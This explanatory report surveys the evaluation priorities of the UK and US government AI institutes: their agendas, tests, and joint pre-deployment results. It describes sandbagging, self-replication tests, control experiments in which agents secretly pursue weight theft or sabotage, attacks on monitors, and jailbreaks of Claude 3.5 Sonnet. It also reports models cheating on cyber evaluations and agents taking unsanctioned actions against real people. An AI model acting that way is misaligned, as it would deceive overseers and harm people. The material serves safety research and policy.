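# Evaluation research priorities of government AI safety and security institutes

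## What are the government AI institutes, and where do their priorities show?

A government AI institute is a public body whose technical staff test advanced AI systems and develop better ways to test them. These institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and on harms serious enough to require a government response, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The UK founded the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under either name). The US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten countries besides the UK now have something similar.

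None of these institutes can study everything. *Our Research Agenda* (AI Security Institute, 2025) describes UK AISI's staff as the world's largest government team in the field. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), put the number of technical experts there at over a hundred. That is not many people to cover malware, pathogens, emotional attachment to chatbots, and models that deliberately underperform on tests. What the institutes choose to study also matters to people outside them, because ministers rely on these teams to understand what AI can do.

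### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In autumn 2023, most testing of frontier models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could check the results. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the UK government asked the companies to publish their safety policies. Alongside those policies, it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a non-binding list of practices for companies, which included external evaluation to verify their claims about their own systems.

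The institute was the government's attempt to supply such an outsider. The Prime Minister announced it on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It opened on the second day of the summit and, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent.

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. It also said that a university or charity could not do the whole job because some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps in making the agent are hard, and states guard that knowledge closely.

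### Testing by agreement

UK AISI cannot demand documents, set conditions or take a product off the market, as a regulator can. Its founders wrote that it was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not certify any system as safe.

Developers voluntarily give UK AISI access to their models before release, for pre-deployment testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the work that voluntary cooperation had made possible but said it cannot guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a risk. UK AISI lost its early access for 17 days in autumn 2026.

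The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Companies may still feel pressure to comply with a White House request, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

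Britain still asks AI companies to cooperate rather than requiring them to, even though the warnings have become more serious. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), UK AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The same day, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

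### What an evaluation asks

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do without being told to, or whether its safeguards against misuse work. People often confuse these three kinds of test.

To test whether a model makes it easier to break into a company's computers, a tester can set up dummy servers before the model's release and hide a string of characters, called a "flag", on each. Retrieving the flag proves the break-in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often uses this format, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), partly because a program can score the test by checking whether the flag was retrieved.

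The tester first tests the model's ability in a chat window, where it produces a page of advice but finds no flags. So the tester connects it to a command line and lets it run a command, read the output and decide what to try next. The model is now working as an agent, meaning it takes many steps using tools, and it finds two of the ten flags.

A score of two may understate what the model can do, because the instructions may have been clumsy or the agent may have run out of steps when it was nearly finished. Testers check this through elicitation, which means trying better prompts and tools, and sometimes extra training or more computing power, until the model shows what it can do. If two weeks of this raised the score to six, a tester who had stopped at two would have falsely reassured ministers.

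A model's capture of six flags doesn't show how much it would help an intruder, who might have captured five with a search engine and enough time. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the AI than with the best alternative. To measure it, testers recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only the web, and compare how far each group gets.

Testers also measure an agent's tendency to do something unasked, which they call propensity. They give the agent a dull, legitimate job on one of the servers, such as clearing out old log files, and leave the flag in a folder that the job does not require. They then see whether the agent goes into the folder anyway. The ability score can't answer this, because a model that finds ten flags on request may never look for one unasked, and a clumsy model may try all the time.

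The tester checks the safeguards last. These are technical measures meant to stop misuse. The developer has trained the public version of the model to refuse requests to break into servers and has put a filter on its outputs. When the model refuses such a request, the tester tries to get around the refusal by rewording the request or posing as the server's owner. If that works in ten minutes, the safeguard is weak, regardless of the model's ability.

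Safeguards also interfere with measuring ability, because a model that refuses a task scores zero, just like a model that can't do it. UK AISI's testers therefore ask developers for a "helpful only" version, one not trained to refuse, and for the means to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. For a closed model, only the developer can provide these, so the voluntary arrangement affects both whether a test happens and how reliably a low score indicates a lack of ability.

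### Running a test and studying the test

In the example, the evaluation gives a score of six out of ten. Evaluation researchers study what can be concluded from that score. Ten servers may be too few to tell a real improvement from luck, and success on dummy servers may not carry over to a defended company network. Someone also has to check that the agent broke in and didn't find the flag through a shortcut the tester overlooked.

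In the institute's founding paper, the UK government planned for both kinds of work. The institute would use existing tests quickly while developing future ones and studying which claims a test can support. One problem identified in the paper was that evaluators can underestimate a system. By 2025, UK AISI had a team for elicitation and another, Science of Evaluations, whose job includes looking for flaws in the institute's own methods and claims. In the US, the NIST page lists both kinds of work, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and a research post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

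The tests an institute runs on every new model may not show its research priorities. It may regard those tests as finished, and its best researchers may be working on problems for which it has no usable test yet.

### Where priorities show, and what stays hidden

Published agendas show the institutes' priorities, but not completely. Britain's AI Security Institute has a long and specific agenda, in which it states that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". The clearest example is dual-use science, meaning AI that is good enough at scientific work to help with medicines or with weapons. It is second in the agenda's list of six risk areas, but it is the only one without its own section, and a footnote explains that the document will not cover the details. In October 2024 the institute had named chemical and biological misuse as one of its two main concerns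 about misuse, because the harms could be so large. The missing section is therefore evidence that the topic is sensitive, and perhaps that it is a high priority.

An agenda is also written to persuade readers. UK AISI wrote that it wanted to attract collaborators and motivate funding for the field, and it labelled its lists of future topics as samples. Subjects that outsiders can help with probably take up a larger share of the agenda than of the institute's working time.

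Mission statements show what a government wants its institute to be for, but they seldom rank priorities. The UK AI Security Institute's official page gives its current mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which could cover almost any project. The American institute's list is more specific, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to concentrate on. It also gives the institute the lead on unclassified evaluations and has it coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose classified work would not appear on a public list.

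Methods papers are better evidence of effort because each takes months of work, but they over-represent work that is safe to publish. At a machine-learning conference in 2025, UK AISI published AgentHarm, a collection of harmful multi-step requests for testing whether agents comply. The institute withheld some of the tasks for its own tests of unreleased models, since developers could otherwise train their models on them.

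Grants and bounties are evidence of an institute's priorities because it spends money on them. UK AISI's first public bounty was for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in data that an agent will read. But bounties suit problems that the public can safely work on, so no institute could offer one for nerve-agent recipes, even if chemical weapons were a priority. Grants are also ambiguous, because an institute may pay outsiders to work on what it cares about most or on what it has decided not to do itself.

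Job adverts list the skills an institute wants, often before it has any work to publish. An institute looking for virologists has plans that its papers may never mention. However, an advert shows only an intention, and sometimes the institute is just replacing someone who left.

The tests an institute runs are an imperfect guide to its priorities. Testers have little time before a release, so their choice of tests should reflect what the institute considers important, but three things distort this record. One is that some tests take much longer than others. The AI Security Institute estimated that automated tests take a few days, while the deepest assessments, with expert attackers and sometimes human volunteers, take several weeks. A count of tests therefore favours whatever is easy to automate, and a single uplift study may reflect more concern than forty automated tasks.

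Access and secrecy also distort how an institute's priorities appear from outside. An institute tests the closed models that developers give it access to, whereas anyone can download and test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 without asking. UK AISI's staff use code names for each major company and each pre-release test, and much of what they find is commercially sensitive or touches on national security. The White House settled its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

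Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, so a topic that appears in several kinds is more likely to be a real priority. Chemical and biological misuse appears in the UK's founding paper, in its 2024 account of what it tests and in the American mission list, so its near-absence from the 2025 agenda should not be taken as a sign that it is a low priority. A topic that appears only in a mission statement, with no papers, funding or tests, is less certain to be a priority.

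The institutes' names and parent bodies have also changed. In July 2026 the British government transferred responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The US institute took its third name after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes that change in terminology.

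| Country | Founded | Present name | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Cabinet Office |
| United States | November 2023 (announced) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce |

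## What did the UK institute set out to study, and how has the list changed?

UK AISI's published priorities grew from four areas of testing in October 2024 to eleven areas of research in May 2025. The institute has not published a new agenda since, although its work in 2026 has gone beyond that agenda in several areas.

### Four areas of testing

UK AISI first explained what it tests for and how it chooses models in "Our approach to evaluations", a blog post dated 9 February 2024. Its first technical results followed in May and covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, agents, and how well safeguards worked.

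In October 2024 the AI Security Institute named four priorities: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Testers working on misuse looked at whether a model could help people cause harm with chemistry or biology, or break into computer systems. The work on societal impacts covered harm from ordinary use, such as unsafe advice or a chatbot that manipulates its users' beliefs. Tests of autonomous systems measured whether an agent could carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. The staff chose these areas mainly by the size of the possible harm, but they also favoured subjects where government has special expertise, such as national security, and tried not to repeat other people's work.

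The October post also described a plan for capability thresholds, which are abilities that would signal a severe risk, for instance because they remove a barrier that now stops attackers. The institute wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. Crossing a threshold should then trigger action to reduce the risk. Without thresholds, nobody has agreed how to respond when an agent's score on the dummy servers rises from two flags to six.

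In November 2024 UK AISI offered a bounty to outsiders for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. This suggests that the institute did not yet have all the tests of dangerous abilities it needed. The later bounty for agent hijacking rewarded people for finding attacks instead.

### A new name and a crime team

The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. In announcing the change, the government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

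Bias and freedom of speech were not among the priorities of October 2024, so this part of the announcement removed nothing from that list. Crime was not entirely new, since the AI Security Institute had written in October that its societal impacts team was already considering how AI could enable criminal misuse. When the institute was renamed, it gave that work its own team.

A larger change followed on 11 March, when UK AISI outlined its approach to technical solutions for misuse and for loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. The October priorities had covered only testing, but the institute now planned to work on solutions as well. Its agenda of 6 May 2025 assigned three teams to that work.

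### The six risks in the 2025 agenda

Cyber misuse is one of the most developed programmes in the agenda. The AI Security Institute worried that AI could sharply increase the number and sophistication of cyberattacks, and it had already built more than 80 automated tests. Those tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so the institute also had cyber and AI specialists work with a model directly and record how little human help it needed. It planned to build cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. It also planned to measure uplift for novices and to study whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same abilities.

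The agenda gives dual-use science a one-sentence definition and no details, for the reasons of secrecy described earlier.

Criminal misuse was difficult to study because nobody knew which crimes AI would make easier to commit on a large scale. The team started by working with government partners to write requests for technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. It reworded each request many times, put the versions to several models, and had another model grade every answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This test measured whether a model complied, but not whether its answer would help someone commit the crime. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only text and single questions. Its next step was to set longer tasks and compare the models' work with that of people using web search. It also wanted to test models that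 generate audio, images or video, which a fraudster could use to impersonate someone.

The autonomous systems team studied whether a model could get around the controls on it and, as a separate question, whether it would try. To map the dangers, the team borrowed fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, where engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The team then split each dangerous ability into smaller ones and wrote tests for those. For example, its RepliBench has 50 tasks related to whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

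Much of this team's planned work concerned sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. The agenda describes three versions. A model might behave badly only when it has evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test. It might recognise a test and hold back. Or it might behave badly so rarely that a short test misses it. If a model does something harmful in one run out of a hundred, ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). The team therefore wanted better ways to sample rare behaviour. It also planned propensity evaluations for self-preservation and for attempts to subvert controls.

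Societal resilience was a new activity for 2025. The agenda starts from uncertainty about how critical sectors were using AI and how fast they would adopt more of it. The team planned to collect data on use and to model large-scale risks, including overreliance on AI, job losses that threaten economic stability, and markets made unstable by many AI agents interacting.

The human influence team studied persuasion, deception and emotional attachment, mostly through experiments with volunteers. In one experiment, a player acting as detective chats with a second player and tries to work out that player's gender. The second player is told either to be honest or to lie. A chatbot can take either role, so the researchers can measure how well it deceives people and how well it works out the truth about them. One of the team's objectives was to find out whether people who ask AI for advice about health,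 relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

### Two teams for measurement in general

In its agenda, the AI Security Institute wrote that evaluators lacked agreed methods, used immature tools and analysed data haphazardly. Besides checking the institute's own work, its Science of Evaluations team wanted to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tested it, using facts about the model and earlier models' results. The team also planned statistical software for evaluations with very little data, which are common when each agent run is long and expensive.

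The other team, Capabilities Post-Training, does elicitation. Without it, governments may underestimate what the best models can do and how soon many people will have the same abilities. At the time, the team's agent had the best result on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, which is some evidence that the team was good at elicitation.

The team wanted to estimate how much money and expertise other people would need to get the same performance from a model, an objective that deserves more attention than its place in the agenda suggests. If specialists with privileged access take a month to bring out an ability, an ordinary criminal may never manage it, but a foreign intelligence service might. A single figure for a model's maximum ability doesn't show this difference. The team also planned to look for the upper limit of what open-weight models can do, because anyone can retrain them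 and their safeguards are generally weaker.

### From finding risks to reducing them

The agenda calls its other three teams "Solutions" teams. Safeguard Analysis is the closest to the 2024 testing, since its staff attack safeguards to see whether they hold. The AI Security Institute expected attackers to target AI systems more as the systems improved, either to misuse them or to disrupt services that rely on them. Besides testing safeguards, the team wanted to develop ways of removing one narrow harmful ability from a model without damaging its other abilities, and to find out whether any safeguard can work on an open-weight model, whose users can train away its refusals.

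The control team assumes that training might fail. Developers can't be certain that current alignment methods, which try to give a model the goals they intend, have worked. Control means limiting what a model could do if they haven't, for instance by restricting its access to systems and having another model monitor it. The team concentrated on AI used inside AI companies, where it may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. The team had released ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces for testing controls, and planned to add to it. In these simulations, an agent has a legitimate job and a secret one, such as stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or sabotaging safety research, which the controls have to catch.

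The institute also sketched what a company would have to show before using such an agent internally. The argument, known as a safety case, rests on three claims about data theft:

- The testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
- The controls work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
- The company has been cautious in predicting the risk of theft from the test results.

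Establishing the first claim is an elicitation problem. If the testers did a poor job, they have shown only that the controls work against a weak opponent, and the rest of the argument fails.

Alignment research was the most theoretical part of the agenda. The AI Security Institute wrote that no known method reliably stops a sufficiently capable AI system from getting around safeguards and causing harm. Its alignment team chose to work first on honesty, partly because an honest system could help with the remaining research without secretly sabotaging it. The team looked for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if training has converged, meaning that it has settled on a stable result, then the system has a certain property, such as honesty. Such a proof is only useful with separate evidence that training converges. Training could fail to converge if the model never tries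 the best behaviour and so never learns it, and the team listed this among the problems to solve.

Another problem on its list concerns debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a less capable judge can pick the right answer. Researchers had found that a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so tangled that an honest debater would need exponentially longer to find the flaw. A judge with limited time can't tell that argument from a sound one. The team was optimistic about finding a solution but expected that it might need strict assumptions, which they would then try to relax. They also wanted to test experimentally whether such arguments turn up in practice and whether debate measurably improves performance.

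### What changed, and what only got a new name

The table compares the list of October 2024 with the agenda of May 2025.

| Subject | October 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Part of misuse | Cyber misuse | Kept, now separate |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Part of misuse | Dual-use science, details withheld | Renamed |
| Crime | A topic for the societal impacts team | Criminal misuse | Expanded into its own area |
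| Autonomous systems | Priority for testing | Autonomous systems | Kept, with more on sandbagging and propensity |
| Manipulation and unsafe advice | Part of societal impacts | Human influence | Renamed |
| Society-wide disruption | A topic for the societal impacts team | Societal resilience | Expanded; new activity for 2025 |
| Safeguards | Priority for testing | Safeguard Analysis | Kept, with work on better defences |
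| Elicitation and test quality | Methods and open questions | Two named teams | Raised to research areas |
| Control and alignment | Not among the priorities | Two named teams | Added |
| Capability thresholds | Work under way | No stated objective | Dropped from the published list |

Dual-use science and human influence are mostly new labels for existing work. Cyber misuse is also a new label, though its tests are more ambitious. The additions are societal resilience, control and alignment. These had some precedent, since UK AISI had announced a series of safety-case projects on loss of control in August 2024, six months before it was renamed.

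The largest additions to UK AISI's agenda are control and alignment, which deal with AI systems that might themselves act against people's wishes. Many researchers would call this work safety, though the institute's new name uses the word "security". The agenda also has plenty about hackers, criminals and hostile states, the threats that word suggests. The institute's spending reflects the additions. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants of the Alignment Project, a fund that by then had £27 million from the institute and its partners. A later section discusses whether politics explains any of these changes.

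Defining capability thresholds is the only item that was clearly dropped from the list. In October 2024 the institute said publicly that it would work out in advance which test results should lead to action. Its 2025 agenda is much longer and includes related work, such as frameworks for connecting cyber tests to real risks, but it contains no commitment to define those results. The institute may have continued the work in private, especially since a threshold for biological weapons would be sensitive.

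### The first broad results

In December 2025 UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first broad public account of its findings from two years of testing. The report covers more than 30 systems and combines their results into trends, so readers can't use it to compare different companies' models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says ministers will use the findings to inform policy and guide their work with AI developers.

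The results cover models released up to October 2025. By then, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which normally requires more than ten years of experience. The institute also measured the length of tasks models could complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In software engineering, models completed hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

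The detailed results began with chemistry and biology, although the agenda had only defined this work. Apparently the institute was willing to publish scores if it kept the most dangerous tasks secret. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and the best models of 2025 beat the experts by up to 60%. Models could also write laboratory instructions that worked when scientists tried them. They were weaker at designing plasmids, the small loops of DNA that genetic engineers use, because they could find the right sequences online but struggled to join them in the right order.

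One experiment measured whether any of this helps beginners. Non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus, some with AI models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, which is odds of one to four, the AI group's success rate would be about 54%. This is a large effect on written instructions, which someone would still have to carry out in a laboratory.

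In tests related to loss of control, models' success rate on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could sometimes sandbag (deliberately underperform) when testers told them to, but AISI had seen no evidence that they tried to sandbag or replicate unprompted. Safeguards had improved, but testers found weaknesses in every system they examined.

The report's list of domains doesn't include criminal misuse, though the government had announced a team for it ten months earlier. The team may just have been too new to have trends to report. In December 2025, UK AISI set out its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which the agenda had called an emerging area, and in early 2026 it published a method for testing how models assist fraud and cybercrime.

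Some of the findings were soon out of date. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the technology trade body, reports that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber challenges. By spring 2026, according to UK AISI's blog, two models had completed one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The time it takes for the length of task a model can handle to double also shrank. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the institute put it at under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Doubling every eight months means almost threefold growth in a year, while doubling every five months means more than fivefold growth.

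### The work since the agenda

No newer agenda had appeared on UK AISI's blog by late November 2026, so the agenda of May 2025 is still the latest. The web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the directors' warning to the Prime Minister, still had a "Research Agenda" link in its footer. The footer is weak evidence, though, because it also lists the institute under the science department, which had handed it to the Cabinet Office in July. UK AISI had described the agenda as a snapshot in time, and it was nineteen months old by December 2026.

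Several of its plans have since turned into published work. By the end of November 2026, UK AISI had tested seven models on two cyber ranges and compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. It had also analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what people have agents do. In October 2026 it published two studies on biological AI, the subject the agenda had left blank. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

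The biggest change is in the study of what models do unasked. The agenda included propensity evaluations, which test for this, only as a future objective. Such behaviour has since interfered with the institute's ordinary testing. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it later disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

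UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, is the closest thing to an updated statement of its priorities. It followed a speech on 22 September in which the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The institute argued that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It set out to identify the technical practices and controls that developers need most urgently.

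Unlike the 2025 agenda, which set out what the institute would study, the October paper is about what AI companies should do. AISI said that it was not trying to impose requirements, but it hoped that the practices could later inform formal technical standards. The agenda had also addressed risks inside the companies, as the control team had already made AI working within developers' own systems its main focus. In July 2026 UK AISI described early lessons from applying this line of research to real systems, by attacking the monitors that companies use internally.

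The agenda covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, in much less depth. The institute told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. The 2025 agenda contains no objective for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, although the subject wasn't new to the institute. In 2024 it had paid the research group Epoch AI to interview researchers about automating their own work, and the Trends Report includes simplified AI research tasks among its tests.

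The government has since given the institute the further job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The Budget also allocated another £500 million to purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement gives no separate figure for testing.

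## What did the US institute set out to measure, and what changed when it became CAISI?

The US institute's work began with a list of dangers in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the definition, which gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control by deceiving people.

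According to NIST, the order required the agency to write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating harmful abilities, such as those relevant to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to make sure there were places to run such tests. In May 2024 US AISI, NIST's new institute for this work, published a strategic vision based on two principles, which NIST gives as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practice, and support the organisations working on the subject. The goals don't mention any particular harm, so the vision gives little indication of what the institute would test first.

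### Guidance on misuse

The institute's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-1, is more specific. US AISI released a first version in July 2024 and an expanded one in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented. The guidance gives developers voluntary advice about deliberate misuse of their models. It does not cover accidents or models that deceive their overseers, although the executive order had listed such deception as a danger.

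Under the draft, a developer begins with a threat profile, which sets out who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks would lead to harm, and which of those tasks the model could help with. The developer then tests the model on those tasks, starting with quick automated tests. These may be enough if they indicate that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but if the results are inconclusive or worrying, the developer moves on to slower and more precise tests. US AISI also told developers to get the best performance they could out of the model, and to allow for the difference when interpreting the score if an attacker could put in more effort than the testers had.

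Some harms are too dangerous or unethical to attempt, so testers need substitute tasks. US AISI advised that a substitute given to a red team (people hired to attack the system) should be at least as easy as the real harm. That way, if a capable team fails at the substitute, it probably couldn't carry out the real harm either.

The draft uses marginal risk as its measure throughout, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the subjects of two long new appendices, cyber misuse and chemical and biological misuse, as high priority. The draft also applies to child sexual abuse images and to intimate images of real people made without their consent. Comments closed in March 2025. NIST's list of the institute's news up to spring 2026 includes both drafts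 but no final version.

### Getting models and experts

In August 2024, US AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models for testing, both before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind. In return, the institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

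In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to draw on other agencies' knowledge of weapons. Its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce continued after the institute became CAISI, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

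### Two joint tests with the UK

US AISI's main published test results come from two exercises with UK AISI in late 2024. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Both models are long out of date, but the reports are detailed enough to show how the institutes worked.

Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say staff first ran a set of practice tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults in the test that might be limiting the model's performance. They fixed the prompts and the software before running the full set.

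Many of the tests ran models as agents. At each step, the testing software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. In US AISI's hacking tests, an agent had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The institute counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

The table gives the main scores for abilities, with the best score among the other models tested in brackets.

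| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models (US AISI) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Some of these gaps are small. UK AISI had only 14 apprentice-level tasks when it tested Sonnet, so the difference between 36% and 29% is one task (five against four). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that the smaller differences could fall within the margin of error.

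o1's lead on the public hacking challenges is more convincing. With 40 challenges, the standard error on a score of 45% is about eight percentage points, which makes a ten-point lead look weak. But all the models faced the same challenges, and o1 solved every one that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that defeated all the others. There is also a discrepancy in o1's apprentice-level score. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the web summary, gives 36%, but the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, the figure in the table.

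o1's software engineering score probably understates its ability. The early version that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They wrote that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. This is the elicitation problem again, and here part of it came from the developer's unfinished product.

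In biology, only US AISI published its findings. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, with a baseline from PhD-level scientists. Without tools, Sonnet did clearly worse than the scientists on questions about DNA and protein sequences. With a Python interpreter and genetics software, it did slightly better than they had. Testing the model only in a chat window would have missed this improvement. The second comparison is also fairer, because the scientists had been able to use tools too.

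On cloning, Sonnet remained well below the experts even with tools. It was also well below them on laboratory protocols and scientific figures, which US AISI tested without the tools because it didn't expect them to help. US AISI recognised that multiple-choice questions can show that a model lacks an expert's knowledge, but not whether a model that matches the experts would help someone in a laboratory. To test that, it recommended uplift studies in which people do practical work.

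The worst results were for Sonnet's safeguards. UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with an unchanged jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) that it had written for the previous version. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied 78% of the time on the first try and with 98% of the requests within five tries. US AISI tried four attacks and graded the answers for helpfulness from one to five. With no attack, 98% of the answers got the lowest grade. Under each attack, at least half got a four or a five.

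The institutes published no safeguard results for o1. The version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so any such results might not have applied to the released model. In both reports, they told readers not to take the findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

The two exercises measured skills relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks, two of the executive order's three dangers. Neither was designed to test the third, whether a model would deceive people to escape control. The exercises also tested whether agents could improve machine-learning models. The order's three examples don't mention that ability, though it affects how fast AI might speed up its own development.

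### Three mission texts

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". US AISI had no power to limit anyone, and its guidance on misuse was voluntary and in draft form.

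The table compares the institute's 2024 texts with CAISI's founding statement and with NIST's current page for the institute under its third name, CAISSI. The first column draws on the strategic vision, the misuse guidance and that year's announcements.

| Subject | US AISI, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Unchanged |
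| The word "safety" | In the name and both principles | Only in the institute's former name | Gone |
| Harms to test for | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; abusive sexual images | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Unchanged |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Unchanged |
| Work with security agencies | TRAINS taskforce | Coordination with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Unchanged |
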